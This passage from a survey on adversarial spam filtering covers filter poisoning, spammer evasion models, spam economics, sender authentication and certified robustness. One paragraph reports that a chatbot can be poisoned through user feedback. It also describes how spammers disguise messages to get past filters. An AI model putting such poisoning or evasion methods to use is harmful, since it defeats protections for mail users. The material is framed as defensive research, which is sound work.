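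A narrower attack needs much less text. A contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a customer can send the customer spam containing the rivals' names and products. In a test with 300 such emails, the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in each target message, and SpamBayes still changed its classification of 60% of those messages.

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences. One trains a small filter with and without each new message, and rejects the message if adding it makes the filter noticeably worse at recognising legitimate mail. This test caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrower attack, because the damage appears only when the rival's bid arrives. The other defence resets the thresholds after each retraining, since poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. SpamBayes then never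 classified legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training messages.

Spammers have tried to train Gmail's filter to accept spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommended limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing the new filter with the old one on the same mail, and requiring the new filter to classify a fixed set of known messages correctly before it goes into use.

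Later work on other systems suggests that a provider shouldn't rely on the volume of honest reports to outweigh false ones. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that the effect of poisoning a chatbot through user feedback depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the total. The weights in a filter that counts words do depend on shares, but a neural network trained on user reports may have the same problem as the chatbot.

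Removing poisoned training data can also remove good data. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), attackers fed wrongly labelled samples to a malware detector that learned from new files. When these samples made up 2.85% of the incoming data, the share of malware caught fell to 86%. A defence removed 95.6% of the most heavily altered samples but kept only 84.5% of the clean ones.

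Precautions against poisoning make retraining slower. Limiting each user's reports makes the filter harder to poison, but it also reduces the evidence from the first few people who notice a new campaign. Giving extra weight to new messages, as Lowd and Meek did, helps the filter adapt but also gives extra weight to any poisoned messages among them.

### Why spam differs from other changing data

In many fields, data change, and when this makes a classifier less accurate, researchers call it concept drift. *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift* (Fernando and Komninos, 2026) describes a typical way to handle it in phishing detection. The system measures how far each new example is from known phishing and legitimate examples, and combines this distance with the classifier's confidence. It records examples that look abnormal for their class, and too many of them suggest that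 the classifier needs retraining.

Methods like this treat drift as a change over time. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, objected that they don't allow the change to depend on the classifier itself. A shop that retrains its sales forecast when fashions change doesn't cause the next change in fashion. But when a provider starts blocking "agenda thanks", spammers have a reason to use other words, so the new filter makes its own training data out of date. A drift detector may also miss a message that the sender has disguised well as legitimate mail.

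### Calculating the spammer's cheapest disguise

Instead of waiting for spammers to react to the new filter, Dalvi and colleagues tried to work out in advance what they would do. Their model spammer starts with a message that the filter blocks and can make various changes to it. Each change lowers the score by some amount and has a cost, such as the time it takes or the customers it puts off. The spammer looks for the set of changes that

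minimises c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, provided that g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ ≥ gap

Here c is the cost of a change, g is how much the change lowers the message's score, and the gap is that score minus the threshold. The spammer makes the changes only if their total cost is less than the gain from getting the message through.

For "cheap mortgage", the gap is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. Suppose that disguising "mortgage" lowers the score by 1.5 but makes the message worth 0.4 less to the spammer, because the odd spelling puts some readers off. Adding either "agenda" or "thanks" lowers the score by 1.0 and the message's value by 0.1. One of these words isn't enough, but together they lower the score by 2.0 and the value by only 0.2, so the spammer adds both. If getting the message through is worth only 0.15, the spammer changes nothing and the filter blocks the message.

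With thousands of possible changes, a program can't try every combination. But the problem resembles packing a bag with limited capacity, and a standard method solves it quickly if the program first rounds the scores.

The filter uses the same calculation in reverse. For each message it receives, it finds the original messages that the spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities:

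P(received message | spam) = the sum of P(original message | spam), over all originals that the spammer would send in this form

In the example, "agenda" and "thanks" each occur in 10 of every 1,000 spam messages when nobody adds them on purpose. If the words occur independently, "cheap mortgage" spam contains neither word about 9,800 times (99 × 99) as often as it contains both. If spammers add both words to every "cheap mortgage" message that has neither, the filter should treat "cheap mortgage agenda thanks" as about 9,800 times as likely in spam as before. This raises the message's score by 9.2 (the natural log of 9,800), from 0.5 to 9.7, so the filter blocks it.

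The adjusted filter treats some messages as less suspicious than the original filter did. For example, the original blocks a bank's letter whose only weighted word is "mortgage". A spammer with that message would have added a good word, so the adjusted filter classifies the unaltered letter as legitimate and delivers it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table gives the results when wrongly blocking a legitimate message was ten times as bad as letting spam through:

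| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by naive Bayes | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Words added | 481 | 93 |
| Characters added | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, naive Bayes missed all the spam, while the adjusted filter missed about as much as naive Bayes had without an attack. The adjusted filter blocked only one legitimate message, in the synonym test, while naive Bayes blocked two. Synonym substitutions were harder to undo, probably because the spammer replaced the suspicious words themselves.

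These results are good partly because the test spammer did exactly what the filter expected. Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows everything about the original filter, always finds the best disguise, and doesn't know that the filter has been adjusted. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that neither side would know the other's costs exactly, but thought each could make a rough guess.

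A spammer who knew about the adjustment could get past it by sending "cheap mortgage" undisguised. The formula gives that message a probability of zero in spam, because the model spammer would always have added words to it, so the adjusted filter lets it through. A spammer could also choose good words at random from a long list. This would spread the same spam over many combinations, so the filter would raise the score of each one by much less.

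### Taking turns

Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns, with the spammer learning from each new filter's decisions. The adjusted filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels. When the spammer added the best good words, the refitted filter stopped counting them as good, so the spammer dropped them. They then became rare in spam again, so the next filter counted them as good and the spammer went back to using them.

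A provider could reduce this effect by keeping older spam in the training data, so that the filter doesn't forget old tricks as soon as spammers stop using them. But older mail also makes the filter slower to learn new tricks, as in the 52-week example.

Another way to anticipate spammers is to attack the filter before they do. In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) simulated an attacker who disguises spam while changing it as little as possible. They added the successful disguises to the training data, retrained the filter and attacked it again until the attacker found no new disguises, usually after 5 to 20 rounds. The training data then include every disguise the simulated attacker would use against the final filter. The filter's total loss on the attacked training messages, a measure of how badly it classifies them,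 therefore can't be higher than its total loss on the full training data.

This guarantee covers only the training messages and one simulated attacker. On emails from Enron's archive, the retrained filters stayed accurate however easy it was to disguise a message, while ordinary filters did badly when it was easy. Li and colleagues also found that retraining did not make classifiers noticeably worse when nobody attacked, but their main test of this used pictures of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about false positives in email.

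Li and colleagues compared their simulated attacker with people who had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The people were much less successful, so the researchers thought simulations probably exaggerate the danger in many cases. Software that automatically rewrites blocked messages may have narrowed this difference since 2016. A simulation can also understate the danger, because it uses only the kinds of change its designers thought of. For example, a filter trained on millions of added words would still have been unprepared for the first image spam.

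Some providers both react to attacks and try to anticipate new ones. Abnormal AI, for example, generates many variations of each attack its system missed and adds them to the training data. One difficulty is that a new attack provides only a few examples, which can easily have little effect on the retrained model.

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, suggested looking for an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing what it does, instead of trying to stay one step ahead. In their example, a provider detects hacked computers by how many emails each one sends. The attacker sends fewer emails to avoid detection, but would earn nothing by sending almost none. The provider lowers its limit on the number of emails, but can't go too far without blocking legitimate heavy senders. The two sides may settle at a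 level where the attacker still makes some money and the provider can't do better by moving the limit.

The calculation requires each side to know what the other gains and loses, which a provider can only estimate. But it can still help a provider decide what to measure. In the simulations, some features that separated good from bad very well at first were of little use at equilibrium, because attackers could easily change them. If no combination of features gives an acceptable result, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues advise measuring something new or making it harder for attackers to disguise what they do.

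## Making abuse cost more than it earns

A filter can make spamming unprofitable without catching every message. Most spam earns very little per message, so a provider may be able to make spammers lose money by blocking enough of it or raising the cost of sending each message.

### The spammer's profit

For a campaign of N messages,

profit = N × (d × r × m − c)

Here d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r is the share of those that lead to a sale, m is what the spammer keeps from each sale, and c is the cost of sending one message. The part in brackets is the profit per message. If it is positive, the spammer does best by sending as many messages as possible, but if it is negative, sending more messages increases the loss.

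Jorgensen and colleagues quote an estimate that a response rate of 0.001% could bring a spammer $25,000 from a $50 product. That means 500 sales from 50 million messages, or $0.0005 in revenue per message, if every message arrives. The estimate leaves out the cost of sending, which would be about $4,000 at the retail price of just under $80 per million messages cited in *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues also found that spammers who advertise for an online pharmacy usually earn a commission of 40% to 50%, so a spammer earning 40% would keep $20 of the $50.

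| Share of spam the filter stops | Sales | Profit if the spammer keeps $50 per sale | Profit if the spammer keeps $20 per sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | $21,000 | $6,000 |
| 90% | 50 | −$1,500 | −$3,000 |
| 99% | 5 | −$3,750 | −$3,900 |

A filter that stops 90% of spam is poor by today's standards, but it makes this campaign unprofitable. The spammer who keeps the full price breaks even when the filter stops 84% of spam, and the one on commission breaks even when it stops 60%.

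A filter just short of the break-even point can lead spammers to send more messages. If it stops 80% of them, the first spammer still makes a profit of $1,000, and would have to send 21 times as many to make the original $21,000. Kanich and colleagues thought filters had had this effect.

Spammers can also look for a cheaper way to send. If a filter stops 99% of their messages, a million messages earn only $5, so the spammer profits only if sending them costs less than $5.

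### What a real campaign earned

The 0.001% in this example is a guess. Kanich and colleagues measured a real response rate by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hacked computers under one operator's control). Storm's central servers sent instructions through intermediate computers to the machines that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of these intermediates and changed the links in the instructions for spam that Storm would have sent anyway, so that recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. They counted a sale whenever a visitor tried to check out, at which point the site showed an error message.

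Over 26 days in the spring of 2008, the results for the pharmacy campaign were:

| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.00303% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.0000081% |

The 28 sales amount to one for every 12.4 million messages. The shopping baskets were worth $2,731.88 in total, and all but one contained male-enhancement products.

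The revenue was about $7.90 per million messages, a tenth of the retail price of sending them. After the pharmacy took its share, a spammer on commission would have needed sending to be about 20 times cheaper to break even. Yet Storm kept advertising the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners ran the campaign themselves, so each extra message cost them almost nothing. Their main expense would then have been the wages of perhaps two or three good programmers.

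Such a business is profitable only if its total income covers its fixed costs. The researchers controlled about 1.5% of the botnet and saw 28 attempted purchases, from which they estimated that the whole campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year. If better filters had stopped 99% of the messages that were getting through, the income would have fallen to $35,000, which wouldn't pay even one of the programmers. The estimate is very rough because it rests on so few purchases, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

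Some filters already kept almost all of this spam out of the inbox. When the researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists, Gmail put about 7 of every 100,000 pharmacy messages in the inbox, Yahoo put about 2, and Hotmail put none. But many smaller mail domains seemed to have no effective protection. Spammers pay little extra to email everyone, so a few providers with weak filters can keep a campaign going that would fail if it depended on Gmail users.

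The response rate depends partly on what the message asks for. Storm also sent fake greeting cards to trick people into installing its software. One of these campaigns got one installation for every 265,000 messages, nearly 50 times the rate of pharmacy sales. Each installation gave the botnet another computer to send spam from, which helps explain why sending cost its owners so little.

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the shops they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society lost about $100 for every dollar of spam revenue. Hern (2012), in *The economics of spam*, a magazine article about their paper, lists wasted time, lost legitimate mail, filtering services and extra servers among the costs they counted. The total depends heavily on the value of people's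 time, but even a large error would leave the cost far above the revenue.

Rao and Reiley concluded that defenders should raise the merchants' costs, for example by interfering with payments. According to a passage quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, they expected this to make many campaigns unprofitable at the going rate of $20 to $50 per million emails.

### Cutting off the payments

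A sale through a spam link relies on a long chain of services. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced one Viagra advertisement from October 2010 in *Click Trajectories*. The web address came from a Russian registrar, the website ran on a computer in Brazil, and the payment page ran on one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

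The researchers wanted to know which link in the chain would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, identified the businesses behind the shops, and bought medicines, fake watches and pirated software from them. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods the spam advertised.

A spammer could replace most of the other services quickly. A new web address cost under a dollar in bulk, and 1,000 hacked computers cost about $200 in Western countries or $5 to $10 in Asia. But few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and opening an account took days or weeks. The researchers found no middleman who would provide one in less than five days.

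"Click Trajectories" suggested that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks that served spammers. Investigators could update a list of those banks with a few test purchases, faster than the merchants could open new accounts. Pressuring the merchants' own banks would be slower, and selling the spam-advertised goods might not be illegal in those banks' countries.

Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and brand owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks. The card networks identified the merchant's bank and threatened it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) tracked the results by ordering repeatedly from 40 networks of online shops over two years. In all but a handful of cases, the merchant's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

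The next table compares what happened after an account went out of use, depending on whether anyone had complained about it:

| What the shops did next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Accepted no more of the researchers' orders | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced merchants to change banks, which was itself expensive. Banks commonly hold back 10% of a risky merchant's income for three to six months to cover refunds, and a merchant who lost an account could lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million.

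Complaints hurt sellers of pirated software the most. After a complaint, 38% of their accounts had no successor that the researchers could buy from, compared with 18% of software accounts without a complaint. For medicines the figures were 13% and 18%, so there is no sign that complaints closed more pharmacies. The numbers are small, but messages on the sellers' forums support the difference. One participant wrote that all the software sales networks had closed. McCoy and colleagues credit a single software company, which pursued every network and then each new account the networks opened. Although one pharmacy advertiser felt that Visa was "burning us with napalm", the complaints about medicines were less thorough.

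Merchants then tried to evade the investigators, much as spammers evade filters. Some phoned new customers or demanded a copy of their identity card to screen out test purchases. Others stopped selling the products of whichever company had complained, or told the bank they were selling groceries or cosmetics. One network processed its software sales through a Spanish car-rental agency's account.

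These evasions cost far more than changing a few words. One advertiser reported that after his pharmacy network began asking for photo identification, only about 10% of his orders went through. That cuts his income as much as a filter that blocks 90% of his messages. The screening also complicates the research, because some shops that refused orders may have still been able to take payments but had recognised the buyer.

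Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that attacking payments could also restrict services that knock websites offline for a fee. But this method depends on customers who expect to pay by card. The software sellers who switched to PayPal or Bitcoin in 2012 had little success, because their customers could easily shop elsewhere. Blackmail victims don't have that choice, so a blackmailer can demand another form of payment, and a phisher who wants a password doesn't need card payments.

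### Evidence that rewording cannot change

A mail provider can't control a pharmacy's bank account, but it can make sending spam more expensive by judging messages on things that are costly to change. The most important of these is the sender's past behaviour. Providers record how much spam has come from each network address and web domain, and how often recipients have complained.

Suppose the invented filter gives a weight of −1.0 to a domain with a long, clean record and 1.0 to a brand-new domain. The bank's letter with the word "mortgage" now scores 0.5 instead of 1.5, so it gets through. The message "cheap mortgage agenda thanks" from a new domain scores 1.5 instead of 0.5, so the filter blocks it. A good reputation lowers the score as a very good word would, but a spammer can't add it by typing it into the message.

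Reputation is useful only if the filter knows who really sent a message. Email's original design lets a sender write any address in the "From" line, and three later standards help receivers check it:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server looks up the list and checks whether the message came from one of them. It checks the return address used for delivery, which recipients normally don't see.
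- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a secret key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a public key that the domain's owner has published. If someone has altered the signed parts on the way, the check fails.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to the address that the recipient sees. At least one of them must succeed for a domain that matches the "From" line. The domain's owner also publishes a request to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

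If a bank asks receivers to reject messages that fail authentication, a phisher can no longer use the bank's exact domain in the "From" line, at least with providers that honour the request. But the phisher can register a similar-looking domain and set up all three authentication standards correctly. The standards establish which domain is responsible for a message, and the filter still has to assess whether that domain is trustworthy.

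Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. These senders must also include a one-click unsubscribe option in marketing mail and keep spam reports below 0.3% of their messages. Google applies the bulk rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook.com and its other consumer mail services in May 2025.

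The limit on spam reports is strict for a spammer. In the example from Jorgensen and colleagues, 100,000 delivered messages produce one sale. If more than 300 of those recipients press the "spam" button, the sender exceeds the limit.

A spammer whose domain is blocked has to buy another. If a new domain costs $1 and each delivered message earns $0.0005, the spammer has to deliver 2,000 messages to pay for it. A provider that blocks each new domain sooner than that makes the campaign unprofitable, whatever the messages contain. In the 2026 "funding" campaign, however, each of the 20 busiest domains sent between about 19,000 and 30,000 messages on 9 February alone, according to Microsoft. At $1 per domain, that would be at most about $0.00005 per message.

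Links are harder to disguise than words because they have to work. A filter can check a link's domain against lists of known spam sites, or open the page and see where it leads. Levchenko and colleagues found that 32% of the spam links they visited redirected the visitor. About 40% of these probably went through a hacked website, and others used free hosting or link-shortening services. A filter that follows the redirects to the end reaches the shop itself, which costs more to move than these disposable addresses.

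The way a campaign sends its mail can also help filters detect it. About 92% of the "funding" messages came from one small block of network addresses, and the senders reused account numbers across hundreds of domains. They built the names of their 20 busiest domains from only 28 words. Signals like these helped Microsoft flag over 99% of the messages.

### Borrowing a good reputation

A spammer with no reputation can pay to use somebody else's. The "funding" senders used ActiveCampaign, whose mail passed the authentication checks. Like many marketing services, ActiveCampaign also replaces the links in its customers' emails with links through its own domains to count clicks. A filter that checked only the first domain in a link therefore checked ActiveCampaign's domain instead of the spammer's.

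A provider can't block a large marketing service without losing a lot of legitimate mail. It can instead keep separate records for each of the service's customers, or deliver the service's mail more slowly when complaints rise. Slower delivery would also hurt honest customers, which gives the service a strong reason to remove the spammers. The service also has information that the receiving provider lacks, such as how a customer paid and when they opened the account.

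An attacker who hijacks an account gets a mailbox with years of normal use. The messages pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC because they come from the right server, and the attacker can write to people who already know the owner. A filter can look for a sudden change, such as a login from a new country followed by hundreds of messages, but an attacker who sends only three or four emails may not cause one.

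Providers can make the accounts themselves more expensive. Google (2015) studied how criminals registered its accounts in bulk, and reported using what it learned to raise the accounts' black-market price by 30% to 40%. This would hurt a spammer whose profit was already small, but it makes no difference to someone who needs only one account to steal a large sum.

### Postage paid in computing time

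Another proposal, from Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), was to make the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle takes some computing to solve, but the recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. The solution depends on the message and the recipient, so a sender can't reuse it for another message or recipient. Someone who writes 20 emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer would need a great deal of computing.

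Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that no level of puzzle difficulty would stop spammers without also hindering legitimate senders. They calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable and to limit spammers who used stolen computers, and got similar answers for both. But records from a large internet provider showed that puzzles of that difficulty would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from sending their usual amount of mail.

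The example from Jorgensen and colleagues shows the problem. If an hour of computing costs 2 cents, a puzzle has to take 90 seconds to cost the $0.0005 that a message earns. One computer could then send 960 messages a day, and a club with 100,000 newsletter subscribers would need 104 computers running all day for each issue.

A botnet's owner pays for neither the computers nor the electricity. Kanich and colleagues saw 75,869 of Storm's computers connect to the intermediates they ran. If each message required a 90-second puzzle and all of these computers solved puzzles around the clock, they could still send about 73 million messages a day. The puzzles would limit how much the botnet could send, but honest bulk senders would have to buy the computing needed to solve them.

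Dwork and Naor had partly foreseen this, and proposed letting regular correspondents skip the puzzle and giving approved bulk senders a shortcut. Debin Liu and Jean Camp later argued in *Proof of Work can Work* (2006) that the scheme becomes practical if senders with a good reputation get easier puzzles. That may be right, but a provider that already knows which senders are trustworthy can use that knowledge directly in its filter. A provider that required puzzles would also have to persuade everyone else to adopt them, because until then it would reject ordinary mail that came without a solution.

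### When each victim is worth the trouble

All these defences work by adding small costs to messages that earn very little. Fraudsters who steal large sums from a few victims can afford far higher costs. In business email compromise, the fraudster poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send money, often by claiming that the supplier's bank details have changed. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 21,442 complaints about this in 2024, with losses of about $2.77 billion, an average of about $129,000 per complaint.

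In the German university experiment, each personalised email cost an estimated $0.03. That is 60 times what a message earns in the example from Jorgensen and colleagues, so personalisation would have to raise the response rate at least 60-fold to pay for itself. It roughly doubled the number of clicks in the experiment, so it makes little sense for selling $50 pills.

The calculation is very different for a fraudster who can steal $129,000 with each success. If each email costs $0.03 to write, one success in 4.3 million covers the cost. If a filter stops 99% of the emails, the fraudster still needs only one success for every 43,000 that arrive. Even if someone whose time is worth $50 an hour spends seven minutes writing each email by hand, one success in about 22,000 covers the cost.

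These figures make fraud look somewhat more profitable than it is. Banks recover some of the money, accomplices take a share, and the average loss covers only frauds that succeeded and that somebody reported. Only a limited number of employees can approve a large payment, too. But a fraudster who kept only a tenth of the average loss would still break even with one success in 430,000 emails.

Reputation is also a weaker defence against fraud that uses only a few emails. They attract few complaints, and a fraudster who expects a five-figure payment can justify buying a hijacked account or spending months building up a clean domain. The filter has to detect the fraud from the message itself, which is hard when it looks like an ordinary invoice.

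The fraudster still has to get the money out, and a company can add a check at that point. Before paying into a new account, an employee can phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The call takes a few minutes, and it works even if the email came from the supplier's real mailbox.

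## What can be proved about a filter

Retraining and economic pressure limit how long a trick works and how much it earns, but they don't rule any trick out in advance. Some researchers have tried to do that by proving that certain changes to a text can never alter a classifier's decision. They call such a proof a certificate. For a filter f, a message x and a stated set of messages S(x), it establishes that

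f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Suppose the invented filter has also learned weights of 0.8 for "bargain" and 0.9 for "remortgage". The sender of "cheap mortgage" may replace "cheap" with "bargain" and "mortgage" with "remortgage", so there are four possible messages. The lowest score among them is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, which is above the threshold of 1.2, so the filter provably blocks all four.

Adding up the lowest weight at each position gives the lowest possible score, so there is no need to score the messages one by one. A 100-word message with nine choices for each word has about 10^95 versions, but this method covers them all by looking up 900 weights.

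### Replacing words with similar ones

A neural network has no table of word weights to look up. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives another way to prove robustness, for networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker could replace every word with any of up to eight similar ones, as long as the result still read fairly naturally. The median review had 10^31 possible versions.

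The method represents each word as a list of numbers. For each number, it finds the smallest and largest value over all the permitted replacements for that word, then works out layer by layer how small or large every later value could become. If the whole range of the final score lies on the correct side of the threshold, no permitted combination of replacements can change the decision.

These ranges also include combinations of values that no permitted text produces, so the method can fail to certify a safe decision. For an ordinary network, it certified only 0.1% of reviews. Jia and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep the ranges narrow, and for the best of these the method certified correct decisions on 74.2% of reviews. A program that searched for harmful replacements reduced the same network's accuracy to 75.0%, so a better proof method could have certified few additional reviews.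 But the network classified only 81% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 89% for an ordinary one.

The ranges widen with every layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too wide to be useful for BERT, though a different method certified 76.45% of the film reviews.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, limit how sharply a network can react to a change in its input. For a single input number that changes by d, their bound is

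|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ M × |d| + ½ × T × d²

where M is the steepest slope the network can have and T is the fastest that the slope can change. Training keeps both small. The paper gives a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a collection of questions sorted by topic, but this is the share of correctly classified texts that survived one search program's attack. A failed attack proves nothing about the replacements it didn't try. The network was also right about only 63.3% of unaltered texts, against 72.6% for an ordinary one, so about 57% of all texts were classified correctly and survived.

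### Changing a few words in any way

None of these sets allows added words, so they exclude even "cheap mortgage agenda thanks". Newer certificates cover any mixture of added, removed and replaced words, up to a fixed number. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) tested one on the SpamAssassin project's collection of spam and legitimate mail.

Their filter makes many copies of a message, deletes most of the words in each copy at random, classifies what is left and takes a vote. Two messages that differ in only a few words often become identical once most of their words have gone. If the filter deletes each word with probability p and the attacker replaces r words, all the replaced words disappear with probability p^r. The share of copies that the filter classifies as spam can therefore fall by at most 1 − p^r:

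share after the change ≥ share before the change − (1 − p^r)

Suppose the filter deletes 95% of the words and classifies 99% of the shortened copies as spam. If an attacker replaces 13 words, the share classified as spam is at least 0.99 − (1 − 0.95^13), or just over 50%, so the majority vote is still spam. With 14 replacements, the bound falls below 50% and no longer guarantees that result. Huang and colleagues extend this reasoning to added and deleted words. They also increase the deletion rate p for longer messages, which remain recognisable with more of their words missing.

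One version classified 96.93% of the test messages correctly, slightly below the 98.02% for the same network without the defence. Its certificates covered an average of about 12 changed words, and the average message in the collection had 228 words. For at least half of the test messages, the filter was right and its certificate covered more than 10^72 texts. These results are far better than those on film reviews.

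The certificates are computed from random samples, so each holds with only 95% confidence. The filter also has to classify 1,000 shortened copies of a message to reach a decision, and another 4,000 to compute the certificate. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) describes a method that needs only one pass through the network and no sampling. In its comparison, voting certified more texts in some tests but made the classifier much less accurate. *CluCERT* (2025) applies voting to large language models, but its random changes replace words with similar ones.

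A spammer can easily write a message that falls outside even a set of 10^72 texts. Lowd and Meek got half of the blocked spam past logistic regression with only about 20 added words, and a message a language model writes from scratch may share hardly any words with the previous one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits is only a proxy for checking whether a text has kept its meaning.

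A certificate also applies to the filter's mistakes. If the filter lets a mortgage offer through and the vote was clear, the proof guarantees that the offer will still get through after a dozen changes. A spammer who has found one such message by the test set attack can then make every copy different without testing any of them.

### The set that would have to be covered

The set that matters for spam contains every message that delivers the payload to a person. For the mortgage seller, it includes "low-cost home loan", a picture of the offer, a friendly note about Thursday's agenda, and wordings that nobody has thought of yet. To prove that a filter blocks all of them, a provider seems to need a program that can tell whether any given message belongs to the set. But a provider with such a program wouldn't need the proof, because it could use the program itself to block those messages. It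 would still have to find out who had asked for a mortgage offer, but the seller couldn't get an unwanted offer through by rewording it.

This is a good argument against waiting for a complete certificate based on an exact test, but a proof can still cover a larger set that is easier to describe. For example, a filter that blocks all mail provably blocks every mortgage offer, even if nobody has defined a mortgage offer. Jia and colleagues similarly use ranges that include impossible texts along with the possible ones. The difficulty with a larger set is how much legitimate mail it contains.

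A proof can also cover part of the set. Some of the payload, such as a link to a known pharmacy, is easy for a program to recognise. A filter that blocks every message containing that link will do so whatever the rest of the text says, so the spammer has to pay for a new address or hide the destination.

A language model could test approximately for the payload. But a proof based on its output would cover only the messages in which the model detects the payload, and spammers would look for messages that it misses.

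### Guarantees from normalisation

Normalisation gives one of the simplest partial guarantees. Let n(x) be the normal form of message x, with disguises removed. If the filter sees only the normal form, then

if n(x) = n(x′), the filter makes the same decision on x and x′

This holds for any classifier, including a large language model, and requires no special training or limit on the number of changes. If the normaliser restores all 65,536 spellings of "mortgage" from the earlier example, each gets the weight of the plain word. If the filter uses the higher of the original and restored scores, disguising a plain message can't lower its score but may raise it, so the filter can still treat disguises as evidence of spam.

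The guarantee doesn't cover synonyms or any disguise that the normaliser fails to undo. Extending it to more disguises can leave the filter unable to tell different words apart, because normal forms have to be consistent. If "1" has the same normal form as both "i" and "l", then "i" and "l" have the same normal form too, and the filter treats "mail" and "mall" as the same word.

Jia and colleagues considered doing this with whole words. They grouped each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary with similar words, then with words similar to those, and so on. One group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that can't distinguish these words is no use for film reviews, and a spam filter would lose a lot of its evidence in the same way. Normalisation is therefore best suited to invisible characters and look-alike letters, where merging loses little.

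### Guarantees against added words

A classifier is monotone if adding features to the input can never lower its score. A weighted sum is monotone if none of its weights is negative. If the invented filter sets the weights of "agenda" and "thanks" to zero, "cheap mortgage agenda thanks" scores 2.5, the same as "cheap mortgage". The sender can add any number of words without lowering the score, so this guarantee covers an infinite set of messages.

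Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured what it costs. They trained logistic regression filters on the public spam collections from the 2006 and 2007 TREC competitions, with and without negative weights. Their attacker knew every weight and added the best good words to each spam message:

| Collection | Negative weights | Accuracy without an attack | Spam caught without an attack | Added words that got all spam through |
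|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Allowed | 96.5% | 99.3% | 7 |
| 2006 | Not allowed | 82.6% | 82.0% | No number is enough |
| 2007 | Allowed | 99.7% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007 | Not allowed | 93.6% | 94.0% | No number is enough |

Adding good words to a spam message can never help it past these filters, but the filters would be unusable on their own because they block too much legitimate mail. If the test mail contained the same share of spam as the full collections, the published figures imply that the monotone filters blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in the 2006 test and 7% in the 2007 test. Without negative weights, a word like "thanks" can't offset "mortgage" in a bank's letter.

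Fleshman and colleagues suggest using an ordinary filter most of the time and switching to a monotone one during an attack. This helps only if the provider notices the attack. A provider could instead run both filters on every message and block it if either one does. Any message the monotone filter blocked would then stay blocked no matter how many words the sender added. With a high threshold, the monotone filter would add few false positives, but the guarantee would cover fewer messages.

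A real system can fall short of such a guarantee. Fleshman and colleagues tested a neural network that detects malware by reading a program's bytes. Attackers got 95.4% of malicious programs past the ordinary version by adding harmless data. The monotone version should have stopped them all, but 0.6% still got through.

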